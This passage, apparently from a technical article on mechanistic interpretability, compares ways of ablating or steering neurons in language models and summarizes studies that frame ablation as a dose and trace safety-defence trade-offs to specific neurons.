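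Their "neurons" belong to attention layers. Each is one entry of the vector that an attention head assembles from other token positions, before the head's output matrix. No activation function keeps these entries above zero, which makes them similar to gated neurons in that respect. The table shows how often three language models predicted the right token after the researchers replaced a random half of these neurons:

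| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.05% | 60.05% | 73.04% |
| Peak | 44.54% | 51.30% | 52.55% |
| Average | 42.39% | 49.71% | 51.10% |
| Zero | 41.77% | 48.03% | 48.69% |
| Best form of resampling | 29.90% | 27.01% | 24.83% |

Replacing neurons' values with the peak did the least damage, but only by a small margin, and in OPT and RoBERTa the variation between runs was about as large as some of the gaps. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons replaced, zero did better than the peak. The small differences make sense because most of these neurons have values spread symmetrically around zero, so the three replacements are nearly the same. They would differ more for a neuron whose usual value is −4.

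Resampling did badly partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Using values from a closely matched sentence is a much milder intervention.

Neither the average activation nor the peak of the activation distribution is a good replacement value for every neuron. If a gated neuron's activation is 5 on about half of the tokens and −5 on the rest, replacing it with the average is nearly the same as setting it to zero. The peak is whichever value is slightly more common. If that is −5, replacing every activation with it changes nothing on about half of the tokens and shifts the activation by 10 on the others.

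#### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They start with a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false version of the same statement. If the neuron's activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

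A dose of 1 keeps the neuron's original activation, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt.

Suppose that the activation is −5 on the true statement and −3 on the false one. The midpoint is −4, and the replacements have these doses:

| Replacement value | What it is | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | double the original | 6 |
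| −5 | the original | 1 |
| −4 | the midpoint | 0 |
| −3 | the partner's activation | −1 |
| 0 | zero | −4 |
| 5 | the original with its sign reversed | −9 |

Setting this neuron to zero erases the difference between true and false, but it also pushes the activation three units past the value for the false statement, outside the range that the two prompts produce. A dose of −1, which Ahmad and colleagues call "inverted", reverses the meaning of the signal but not the sign of the activation, which is still negative in this example.

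The size of an intervention matters because later parts of the model respond to it. When researchers ablate one component, others often seem to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these other components already counteract the first one in the intact model, and that they do so less when its signal weakens, rather than reacting to damage.

They tested this in four instruction-tuned models, all from families that use gated layers, with a task in which the model judges statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons whose signal accounts for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then varied the dose on these neurons and measured the contribution $E$ of other components further on. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

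$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For a component with an own value of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −2, the contribution is −1 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0 and 3 at a dose of −1. The component opposes the answer in the intact model and supports it at the other two doses, although its weights haven't changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron's contribution went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the dose moved away from the original.

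Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 negative and 16 positive. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. The proportion of negative slopes may differ for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones whose write directions promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

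Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and no longer follows the straight line. Zeroing the neuron in the example is a dose of −4, well outside the range in which the rule was tested. The measured effect would combine the loss of the neuron's signal, the loss of its constant output, and the response of later components to an unusual value.

### Pushing neurons up or down

Steering a neuron also requires choosing which direction to move it. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) faced this choice in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, which studies why a defence against one kind of harmful behaviour can make another kind worse. They used two Llama models and one Gemma model, all gated. They roughly measured each risk by the probability of a telling first token, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request.

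They ranked neurons by absolute attribution, using integrated gradients, so a neuron with a strongly negative attribution could rank as high as one with a positive attribution. To choose how many neurons to keep, they changed the top-ranked neurons together and measured how far the risk token's probability fell. The sign of each neuron's attribution determined the direction of the change.

The sign of a neuron's attribution shows whether to strengthen or weaken its existing output, but it can give the wrong direction for adding or subtracting a fixed amount. For example, a neuron with an activation of −5 and a gradient of −0.4 has an attribution of 2. The positive attribution means that the neuron supports the risky token, so it should be weakened. Halving the activation to −2.5 lowers the token's score by 1, but subtracting 1 from the activation gives −6 and raises the score by 0.4. The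 sign of the gradient shows whether to add or subtract. It is the opposite of the attribution's sign whenever the activation is negative.

The second stage of the study avoids this problem by trying both directions. Meng and colleagues took neurons that ranked highly for two risks, raised and lowered each one's activation by its root-mean-square value, which ignores sign, and measured both risks each time. For a neuron that stays at −5, this value would be 5, so raising the activation would bring it to zero and lowering it would double it to −10. For a neuron at +5, lowering the activation would bring it to zero and raising it would double it to +10.

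They assigned a direction only if both pushes had statistically significant effects that pointed the same way along the scale. If raising the activation increased one risk and reduced the other, they called the neuron "conflict-entangled". This label does not depend on the sign convention. Flipping the signs of a neuron's up weights and write vector reverses the effect of raising its activation on both risks, so the two effects remain opposed.

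Meng and colleagues found between 30 and 185 conflict-entangled neurons in each of seven case studies. In one, a defence meant to protect private information had made a model with 1 billion parameters more likely to help with harmful requests, raising the average probability of the risky token from 23.8% to 30.9%. Restoring 83 conflict-entangled neurons to their activations in the original model lowered the probability to 24.1%. Across the five cases in which a risk had increased, restoration undid between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase. Restoring random neurons with similar activations had a smaller effect.

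Restoration works for both positive and negative activations because it returns each neuron to its value in the original model, so it needs no general rule for choosing a replacement. A neuron that was at −5, for example, goes back to −5. The method can be used here because an undefended version of the same model is available. It shows that the neurons matter as a group, but the reported results don't separate positive from negative activations.

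Meng and colleagues also repeated the defence training with these neurons' gate weights, up weights and write vectors frozen. In the same five cases, this removed between 35% and 196% of the increase in the actual risk scores, which is stronger evidence than a change in one token's probability. In one case the figure exceeded 100%, meaning the risk fell below its original level, so part of the benefit may come from limiting the training in general.

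### A matched test of positive and negative activations

None of these experiments directly compares removing negative activations with removing positive ones in the same gated model, and neither do the studies of rankings. A fair test would use equal numbers of neurons from the same layers, and would match the two groups on the length of the vectors they add and on how far their activations are from their averages. Otherwise, removing one group might do more damage because it contains more neurons with a large constant output.

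In gated models, training is equally likely to produce a neuron or the same neuron with the sign of its activations reversed. Removing the negative activations should therefore do exactly as much damage, averaged over many training runs, as removing the matching positive ones. A single model could deviate from this if a few very influential neurons happened to be oriented the same way, or if its developers started training from weights that were not symmetric around zero.

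If altering positive activations and altering negative activations damaged a model equally, that would not show that both matter equally in a typical neuron. The damage could also be equal if half of the neurons affected the output only when their activations were positive and the other half only when theirs were negative.

To find out how often both sides of a neuron matter, researchers would first need to flip the sign of some neurons so that the side with larger activations is always positive. They could then remove only the negative side of every neuron and compare the damage to the model with the damage from removing an equal amount of output from the positive side. If removing the negative side did much less damage, one set of text examples per neuron might be enough, provided that the examples came from the side with larger activations.
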